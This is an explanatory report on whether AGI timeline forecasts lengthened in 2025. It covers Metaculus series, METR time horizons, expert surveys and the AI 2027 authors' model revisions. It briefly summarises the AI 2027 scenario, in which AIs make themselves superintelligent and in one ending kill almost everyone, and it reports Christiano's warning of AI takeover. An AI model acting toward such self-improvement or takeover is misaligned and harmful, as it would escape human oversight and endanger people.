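# Whether AGI timeline forecasts partly reversed in 2025

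## What AGI forecasts measure and what would count as a reversal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and online crowds publish estimates of when it will arrive, known as timelines. Between 2020 and 2024 many of these dates moved earlier, some by decades. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that follows the subject, reports that short timelines became common around the start of 2025, that opinion moved back towards later dates in the second half of the year, and that many experts suddenly began to predict very rapid progress in early 2026. Whether the 2025 shift counts as a reversal depends on what the forecasts measured, since two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may have different machines and different probabilities in mind.

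### A timeline is a spread of dates

A single year such as "2030" usually summarizes a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points among the possible arrival dates and keeps a few for "never". Here is an invented example of what a forecaster might have written at the end of 2025.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 12% | 17% |
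| 2028 | 14% | 31% |
| 2029 | 11% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| 2031 | 7% | 58% |
| 2032 | 6% | 64% |
| 2033 | 5% | 69% |
| 2034 | 4% | 73% |
| 2035 | 3% | 76% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 88% |
| 2046–2100 | 8% | 96% |
| After 2100 or never | 4% | 100% |

The modal year is the most likely year, here 2028. The median date is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here late in 2030. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the probability, from the date the cumulative probability passes 25% (during 2028) to the date it passes 75% (during 2035).

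The mode falls before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. The most likely single year is 2028, but only 31% of the probability falls by the end of that year, and the other 69% is spread over later years. Most timelines skew this way because AGI cannot arrive in the past, while delays have no upper limit. One example is the crowd forecast that journalists cite most often, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus is an online platform that pools its users' forecasts and scores them for accuracy. In one snapshot, with 1,499 forecasters, the median was April 2030 and the quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038. The lower quartile was three and a half years before the median and the upper quartile was eight years after it, with 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199.

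The mode and median can also move differently when a forecaster changes their mind. If a forecaster moves two points from each of the years 2026 to 2030 in the table to the decades after 2035, the modal year stays at 2028 while the median moves to 2032. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the group's old modal year with new forecasts built on medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, already had a median of 2028 when it came out, so a comparison that starts from 2027 adds about a year to the apparent change in Kokotajlo's forecast.

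### What the forecasters mean by AGI

Metaculus counts a single unified software system as "general AI" if it meets four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges trying to expose it can exchange text, images and audio with it. It must also have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, answer expert questions in many fields, and score 90% on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* resolves by the same criteria. However, Manifold displays the mean of the traders' distribution, which is usually later than the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

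Under the robotics condition, a system could outdo every lawyer and programmer and still fail for lack of dexterity. The Metaculus date may therefore move later because robots are slow to improve. However, the four conditions don't test months of independent work or original scientific insight, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Metaculus also runs an easier version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which the user Anthony posted in 2020. It concerns a system that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. The system must pass a simpler Turing test and score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve. It must also handle the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from an image of the page, and explore all 24 rooms of the video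 game Montezuma's Revenge. It needs no robotic skill. Shortly after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the crowd expected the weaker system in January 2026 and the general one in October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The dates were almost six years apart largely because the definitions differed.

Other forecasters define AGI differently or not at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade such predictions, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Its median forecast in mid-2026 was 2050, while Metaculus users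 expected AGI about twenty years sooner. Some of that gap must come from the different definitions and some from the different respondents, but the published dates alone don't show how much comes from each. It is safer to track change by comparing two forecasts from the same series, provided its wording has stayed the same.

Even then, the group of forecasters may change. The weaker Metaculus question had about 20 forecasters early on and 747 by the time of The Decoder's article, so part of any shift in its forecast may come from new people joining rather than from earlier forecasters changing their minds.

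### The shortening from 2020 to 2024

In 2020 the Metaculus median for general AI was about 50 years away; by December 2024 it was about 2031. Much of that change happened in a single year, when OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Decoder reported that the median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the twelve months before its article, and there was little net change from then to the end of 2024. The forecast for the weaker question moved similarly, from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 a year later. Academic forecasts moved less. In Katja Grace's surveys of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. Later movements look small by comparison. The Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033 in late October 2025 and November 2030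 in a 2026 reading.

### The time horizon

Forecasters who want to rely on data rather than opinion often start from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR timed professionals on tasks that ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of files (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-card code (8 hours). It ran AI models on the same tasks, fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time, and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had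 doubled about every seven months since 2019, and if that continued, it would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

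Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR (2026) cautioned that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

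METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR estimates that the best models can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. Turning such a trend into an AGI date requires further assumptions, which can affect the date more than the data do. METR noted that in the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter for how sharply growth accelerates can shift the arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

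### What "reversal" could mean

Someone who says that AGI timelines reversed in 2025 may mean that the forecast dates moved later, that this move undid a good part of the earlier shortening, or that forecasters should have expected it. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

Checking whether forecast dates moved later requires comparing the same statistic on the same question at two points in time. A forecaster who says AGI is "five years away" in both January 2025 and January 2026 has moved the date a year later, although the expected wait hasn't changed. Here, "lengthening" always refers to the date, not the wait.

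The reversed share is the number of years by which a forecast lengthened, divided by the number of years by which the same series had shortened beforehand. Suppose a forecaster's median reached its earliest point, 2029, at the start of 2025 and had moved to 2032 by the end of that year. The forecast lengthened by three years, but how much it had shortened beforehand depends on where the count begins, as these invented figures show.

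| Count begins in | Median at that time | Shortening by early 2025 | Reversed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2060 | 31 years | 10% |
| 2020 | 2045 | 16 years | 19% |
| 2022 | 2033 | 4 years | 75% |
| 2023 | 2031 | 2 years | 150% |

The share of a forecast's earlier shortening that has been reversed means little without a starting year. The AI Futures Project reconstructs Kokotajlo's median as 2070 in 2018, 2030 in November 2020, 2027 from the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. The reversed share is about 8% counted from 2018 and about 115% counted from November 2020. (The 2018 figure is a guess based on a single probability that Kokotajlo entered on Metaculus, and the 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return" rather than to AGI.) On the Metaculus question, counting from 2020 includes the whole fall in the median, while counting from mid-2023 leaves almost no shortening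 to divide by.

Whether a move was foreseeable is a question about rationality, and probability theory supplies a standard for it, which goes by the name of conservation of expected evidence. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance of coming about:

P(A) = E[P(A | new evidence)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032 and is waiting for a major new model. The forecaster sees a 25% chance that the model will impress, which would raise the forecast to 70%, and a 75% chance that it will not, which would lower the forecast to 30%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, which equals the current forecast, as the rule requires. The forecaster knows in advance that the forecast will probably fall, but this is not an error, because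 the possible rise is less likely but large enough to balance the fall. If an unimpressive model would instead lower the forecast to 20%, the weighted average would be 32.5%, and the forecaster should already give 32.5%.

A single lengthening of timelines after disappointing news therefore does not show that the earlier dates were wrong. The fact that many forecasters moved together adds little evidence, since they were all reacting to the same few events.

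The rule applies to probabilities, so a median date can drift in a predictable direction without breaking it. In the first table, if 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI or other news, the forecaster removes the 17 percentage points assigned to those years and rescales the remaining 83 to total 100. The median then moves from late 2030 to January 2032, with about four months of the change in the first year and ten in the second. The forecaster could have predicted this change with 83% confidence, since they gave AGI a 17% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

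## How far crowd, expert and individual forecasts moved

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives both dates in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode recorded on 29 January 2026. He calls the change a fair reflection of the mood in the AI industry. The two dates understate the swing, because the median moved earlier in the opening weeks of 2025 before moving later, and it reversed direction again after January 2026.

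### The Metaculus series

On 22 February 2025, Metaculus showed a median AGI forecast of 4 April 2030, the earliest on record for that year. By July the median was 2033, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an introductory reference page. Metaculus showed June 2033 at the end of October, and the furthest-out median is Wiblin's figure of November 2033. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a snapshot from 15 March 2026, gives September 2032. The most recent Metaculus reading is 8 November 2030.

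That last reading is undated, but it was taken after Metaculus resolved a question about Italy's gas stocks on 15 May 2026 and no later than 26 October, when a copy of the listing already existed. Events in November therefore could not have influenced it.

| Date of reading | General AI: median | General AI: middle half of the probability | Weakly general AI: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 2031 | – | – |
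| January 2025 | July 2031 | – | – |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | – |
| July 2025 | 2033 | – | 2 May 2027 |
| About 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 17 October 2027 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – | 20 February 2028 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | – |
| End of March 2026 | about August 2032 | – | – |
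| Mid-May to late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 3 September 2027 |

The median lengthened by 28 months from January to January, slightly less than the two and a half years Wiblin mentions. It lengthened by 43 months from the February low, but that figure is less reliable because it starts from a single day's reading.

Most of this movement came before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By July, the median had already moved from April 2030 to sometime in 2033. The July figure gives only the year, so the median moved at most five months later between July and the end of October, and it may even have moved slightly earlier. Disappointment with GPT-5 may have kept the median from moving earlier again, but it can't have caused the move to 2033.

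Either measure of the lengthening is small beside the shortening since 2020, but not beside the shortening since 2023.

| Count begins in | Median at that time | Reversed share, with July 2031 as the low | Reversed share, with April 2030 as the low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 6% | 9% |
| 2022 | mid-2057 | 9% | 13% |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | October 2031 | over 900% | about 240% |

The 2025 shift was a minor correction compared with the change since 2020, but it left the median forecast two years later than it had been after GPT-4's release.

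The expected wait grew by less than the forecast date moved. The median wait rose from 6.5 years in January 2025 to 7.8 years in January 2026, an increase of about 1.3 years.

Some of the lengthening would have happened even if no forecaster had changed their mind, because months passed without AGI arriving. The February 2025 distribution had a quarter of its probability before October 2026. If ten percentage points of that fell in the eleven months up to January 2026, removing them and rescaling the other 90 puts the new median at the old 55th percentile. The quartiles imply roughly five points of probability per year around the median, so the date would have moved about a year later. This rough estimate suggests that about a quarter of the 43 months came from the passage of time. The same effect pushed the median later in 2026, so the change of view behind that year's shortening was larger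 than the raw dates suggest.

New participants probably mattered less. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October, so newcomers were about a sixth of the later total. They could have moved the median by three years only if their forecasts differed sharply from everyone else's.

The spread of dates also changed. Between February and October 2025, the lower quartile moved two years later, while the upper quartile moved more than seven years later, from April 2038 to June 2045. Forecasters had become less certain, and many took a long delay much more seriously. By the 2026 reading, the upper quartile had moved back to October 2036, earlier than in February 2025, but the lower quartile, at March 2028, was still almost a year and a half later than in February 2025. The middle half of the probability covered 11.5 years in February 2025, almost 17 in October and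 8.5 in the 2026 reading. In that reading, the crowd gave less probability than in February 2025 both to AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027 and to a delay into the 2040s.

### What the neighbouring questions add

The Metaculus forecast for Anthony's question about weakly general AI, which requires no robotic skill, moved much less. On 18 July 2025 the median was 2 May 2027, with quartiles of December 2025 and May 2030. The median later slipped to October 2027 and then to February 2028. It was about two years away at all three readings, because the date moved back only slightly faster than time passed during the second half of 2025.

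The gap between the forecast dates for the weakly general system and the later, general one narrowed from five years and eight months in October 2025 to three years and two months in the 2026 reading. Over that period, the weakly general date moved six weeks earlier and the general date moved 31 months earlier. Nearly all of the 2026 shortening was therefore in the expected time between a system that handles a set of college-level tests and one that can also assemble a model car and answer expert questions.

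Metaculus also has a question on how many months will separate weakly general AI from the first superintelligent AI. The median was 32.8 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in the 2026 reading. Added to the forecast dates for weakly general AI, the October figure puts superintelligence in about July 2030, almost three years before Metaculus's median for general AI. On the 2026 figures, superintelligence would come in January 2030, ten months before general AI.

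Some mismatch between the related questions is expected, because medians of skewed distributions do not add up exactly, only about 350 people had answered the superintelligence question, and the robotics condition delays the general date. But the mismatch is nearly three years, which is more than timelines lengthened from January 2025 to January 2026, so the Metaculus dates are better evidence of direction than of the exact year.

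### Whether dates ended later than before reasoning models

Wiblin makes the stronger claim that by the end of 2025 forecasts were later than they had been before reasoning models appeared. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024. The Metaculus median of November 2033 is roughly two years later than the medians in 2023 (October 2031) and December 2024 (about 2031). Kokotajlo's median also fits the claim, moving from 2027 before o1 to December 2030 in January 2026.

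However, the Metaculus comparison has no reading between 2023, more than a year before o1 appeared, and December 2024, three months after. If the crowd's median had moved to 2033 in the summer of 2024 and come back when o1 appeared, the dates of late 2025 would only have returned to their earlier level. The claim is likely to be right if the median stayed near 2031 between the two readings, but it had stopped being true by the 2026 reading, when the median was about a year earlier than in 2023.

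The median fell 36 months from its peak of November 2033. This reversed all of the lengthening between January 2025 and the peak, or about five-sixths of the lengthening between February and the peak.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. All four surveys took place before timelines lengthened in 2025, so they can't show whether ordinary researchers also moved their dates later. They do show how this group's dates were changing before then, and how much the answers depend on the wording of the questions.

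The 2047 median for machines that outperform humans at every task comes from the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts describes in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027, but a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116. That 2116 date was 48 years earlier than the 2022 forecast of 2164.

The 2047 date is the earlier of two answers from the same population. It is the forecast for machines that do every task better than people, while the forecast for machines that can do every job is 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because a machine that does every task better than a person could presumably do every job. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and gets a combined median of 2073.

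The change between survey rounds is more trustworthy than either round's forecast date. The questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were nearly identical to those of 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project keeps every wording in later rounds because wording had affected earlier respondents' answers. But some of the shift between 2022 and 2023 may come from a wider pool of respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 15% took part.

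The project also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner. A fully representative sample might therefore have given somewhat earlier dates.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The title continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the overall movement was still towards earlier dates, but at least one forecast moved later. VentureBeat reported that respondents in 2023 thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which would be about 2050. In the later survey the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated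 it*. A difference of about four years on one task three decades away is little more than noise, though it does suggest that the excitement over o1 had not changed most researchers' expectations about mathematics by the end of 2024. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Researchers whose median for human-level AI was in the 2040s had never adopted the short timelines of early 2025, so they had much less reason to lengthen their forecasts after a disappointing year.

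### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel estimated twice how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, first in June to August 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

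The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
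| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute compared the same people, so new recruits can't have produced the change. The averages combine moves in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than one level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

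This comparison is limited evidence about the 2025 lengthening of timelines. The panel forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, and a person can raise that estimate without changing their AGI date. The two rounds were also poorly timed to detect a temporary shift. Metaculus users had already lengthened their timelines by the first round and had begun to shorten them again before the second. If LEAP's members grew more sceptical in the autumn of 2025 and recovered by April, two measurements nine months apart would miss it. The comparison does rule out a lasting loss of confidence among these experts between the summer of 2025 and the following spring.

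The panel's median AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, can't show whether forecasts moved, because the institute first asked the question in 2026. The dates also assume that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that assumption, the median expert forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

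A median comparable with Metaculus's has to include the 20% chance that it never happens this century. An overall probability of 50% then corresponds to 62.5% of the conditional distribution (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, at around 2057. This is approximate because the published figures are medians of separate answers, but it puts the LEAP experts' median about 27 years later than the Metaculus crowd's. The requirement that most panellists agree may make the experts' date later, because agreement could lag behind the technology.

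Individual experts also differ by more than any group's forecast moved in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, illustrates this with LEAP's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%. The review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, so a panel's median may partly reflect who agreed to join.

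### Company leaders and individual forecasters

In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date. Early that year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Wiblin describes as normally more cautious, thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or roughly 2028 to 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years, or by about 2027 or 2028. The crowd's February median of April 2030 was near the late end of Hassabis's range.

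These leaders showed little sign of pushing their dates back when the crowd did. At the end of October 2025, when the Metaculus median was June 2033, Metaculus displayed a TechCrunch headline in which Altman promised a "legitimate AI researcher" at OpenAI by 2028. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 was prominent enough that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote an essay questioning it. Greenblatt also published revised dates of his own after GPT-5.

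Altman's target is weak evidence that his timeline stayed the same, because an automated researcher is a different milestone from AGI and he had given no date for AGI in January. Still, he announced this ambitious goal in a month when outside forecasters had become more cautious. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to sound confident, since they depend on investors who expect rapid progress. In October 2026, Todd found that their predictions had been only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

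Leaders of AI companies were confident, but a senior employee at one of them told Wiblin that the experience of 2025 had lengthened their own timeline. This person had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make models much better at messier work. By the end of the year, they had more or less ruled out that route to very rapid progress.

Outside the companies, timelines lengthened most among people who had expected AGI soon and who updated often. *AI 2027*, Greenblatt and the Metaculus crowd all moved to later dates. Others, such as the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, did not have short timelines to begin with. Their episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast was titled "AGI is still 30 years away". Wiblin describes a separate conversation among journalists and academics, many of whom took GPT-5 as proof that AI progress had more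 or less stopped. Their view made the public mood of late 2025 look more pessimistic about AI progress than published forecasts, which had moved by two or three years.

Patel's own views changed considerably over the following year. In 2025 Patel argued that AGI was not right around the corner, because models did not learn on the job as people do, and observed that they were becoming impressive much faster than useful. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In the same month the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

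These revisions followed a METR report on how fast AI research was accelerating, so they are no more independent of one another than the 2025 shifts to longer timelines were. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. The revisions came after the latest Metaculus reading, so its forecast of November 2030 may already be out of date.

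## Why the authors of AI 2027 moved their dates later and then earlier

Members of the AI Futures Project have documented their changes of mind more fully than most forecasters, giving a reason with almost every new date. Those reasons help distinguish changes based on what they learned about AI from changes caused by fixes to their forecasting model.

### What the scenario's year meant

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that begins in mid-2025. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AIs help it improve AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027, they come close to automating all of the company's coding, and China steals the model. Within about a year, the AIs have made themselves superintelligent, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the race with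 China continues and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and ends up with AIs that probably share human goals.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice of 2027 in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Work began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo thought that models were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had done little training on such tasks. He also knew of no benchmark that would still have room for improvement after 2027 if trends continued.

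By the time the group published, Kokotajlo's median had slipped by a year, but changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story. Scott Alexander, the blogger who made the text more readable, explained this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that the other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He added that readers might think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance of events moving that fast.

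### How far the two series moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland use AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are the AI Futures Project's reconstructions of their median forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
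| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The group reads a year given without a month as the middle of that year. On that basis, each forecaster's median date was about three and a half years later in January 2026 than at its 2025 low. As before, the share of the movement that was reversed depends on the starting point chosen.

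| Forecaster | Count begins in | Median at that time | Shortening up to the low point | Reversed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | 2050 | 23 years | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2022 | 2029 | 2 years | about 170% |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | 29 years | 12% |
| Lifland | January 2024 | 2038 | 7 years | 50% |

Lifland's median in January 2026 was roughly the same as in mid-2024. Kokotajlo's was later than any he had given since early 2020. He had adopted a short timeline very early, when few others took such dates seriously, so his forecast had barely shortened in recent years and a modest delay was enough to reverse that shortening.

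### News about AI and repairs to the model

Kokotajlo first moved his date later in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out and six months before GPT-5. He did so while the Metaculus median was at its earliest point. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing for the scenario's timelines model. He added that events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions.

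The same project led Lifland to an earlier forecast. The two versions of its model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that could take over the coding in AI research. These dates were earlier than Lifland had expected, and they helped move Lifland's AGI median from 2032 to 2031. The project had moved Kokotajlo's forecast later, so the gap between the two forecasts narrowed from about five years to three.

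Lifland's next two changes were also due in large part to modelling. In July 2025 he moved his forecast to 2033, after corrections to the timelines model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In November he moved it to 2035, after early results from a replacement model. News about AI can therefore explain at most two of the four years he added, and probably less, since July's change had both causes.

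News played a larger part for Kokotajlo. In August 2025 he moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, whose assessment he broadly shared. In November he said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. These two steps account for about two of the three and a half years by which his date moved. February's step accounts for another year, and the rest came by January 2026, when the group had just released its new model.

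The two kinds of reason are hard to separate completely, because a forecaster who finds progress disappointing has more motive to look for mistakes that made the old dates too early. But the corrections to the original model fixed real faults, several of which an outsider found.

### The original model and titotal's criticism

The original model required a superhuman coder to be about 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheap as a human. The simpler of its two versions projected METR's time horizon forward, starting from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years.

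The shape of the growth mattered more than either choice. Lifland told AXRP that the original model put 45% of its weight on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% on superexponential growth, in which doublings get faster. The remaining 10% went to growth slower than exponential. In the superexponential case each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings took 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The time needed for n doublings was

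t(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The table applies the formula to both thresholds, with 2,000 working hours per year and no allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if growth is exponential | Time if growth is superexponential |
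|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. The difference adds more than two years on the exponential curve but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

The authors preferred the other version, called "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added about two years for the remaining skills, such as handling more complex software. The forecasters estimated those delays directly. Both versions then moved the date earlier, on the assumption that better AI would speed up AI research.

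In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long examination of the model and its code. His main objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, so the starting horizon hardly affects the date. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also given the 10% figure no range of uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

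There were other faults. titotal ran the assumed research speed-ups backwards and found they implied that AI had accelerated research since 2022 by far more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. The write-up of the preferred version presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used a date that the forecasters had entered by hand. The group also publicly shared a graph, presented as its forecast, that did not come from the model.

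titotal also showed how little METR's data could settle. He fitted two curves to the 11 data points then available, and they matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. This is a stronger objection than any single coding error, because correcting the errors would not tell a forecaster which curve to use.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and argued that decision-makers need some forecast, even a rough one. They first wrote that the criticism would not significantly change their overall median, but later amended this to say that it might. In July, Lifland moved his AGI median two years further into the future.

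### Why the replacement model gave later dates

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the original had. The group now defined full coding automation as Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

Lifland raised the probability of superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%. That change would bring the dates forward, so it can't explain why they moved later. Lifland's main argument in the AXRP interview was that AIs will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. Lifland also thought that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one.

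The dates moved later mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could fully automate coding. The original model had depended heavily on this early speed-up. In one of titotal's comparisons, removing it made Lifland's median for a superhuman coder four years later, so a lower estimate of the speed-up could account for most of the difference between the models. The AI Futures Project has since also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

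The new model also allows for slower growth in the resources companies put into AI. It ties the time horizon to effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. Lifland pointed out that investment in chips and hiring of researchers can't keep growing at their current rates into the 2030s. In the model, progress slows unless AI takes over much of the research before then.

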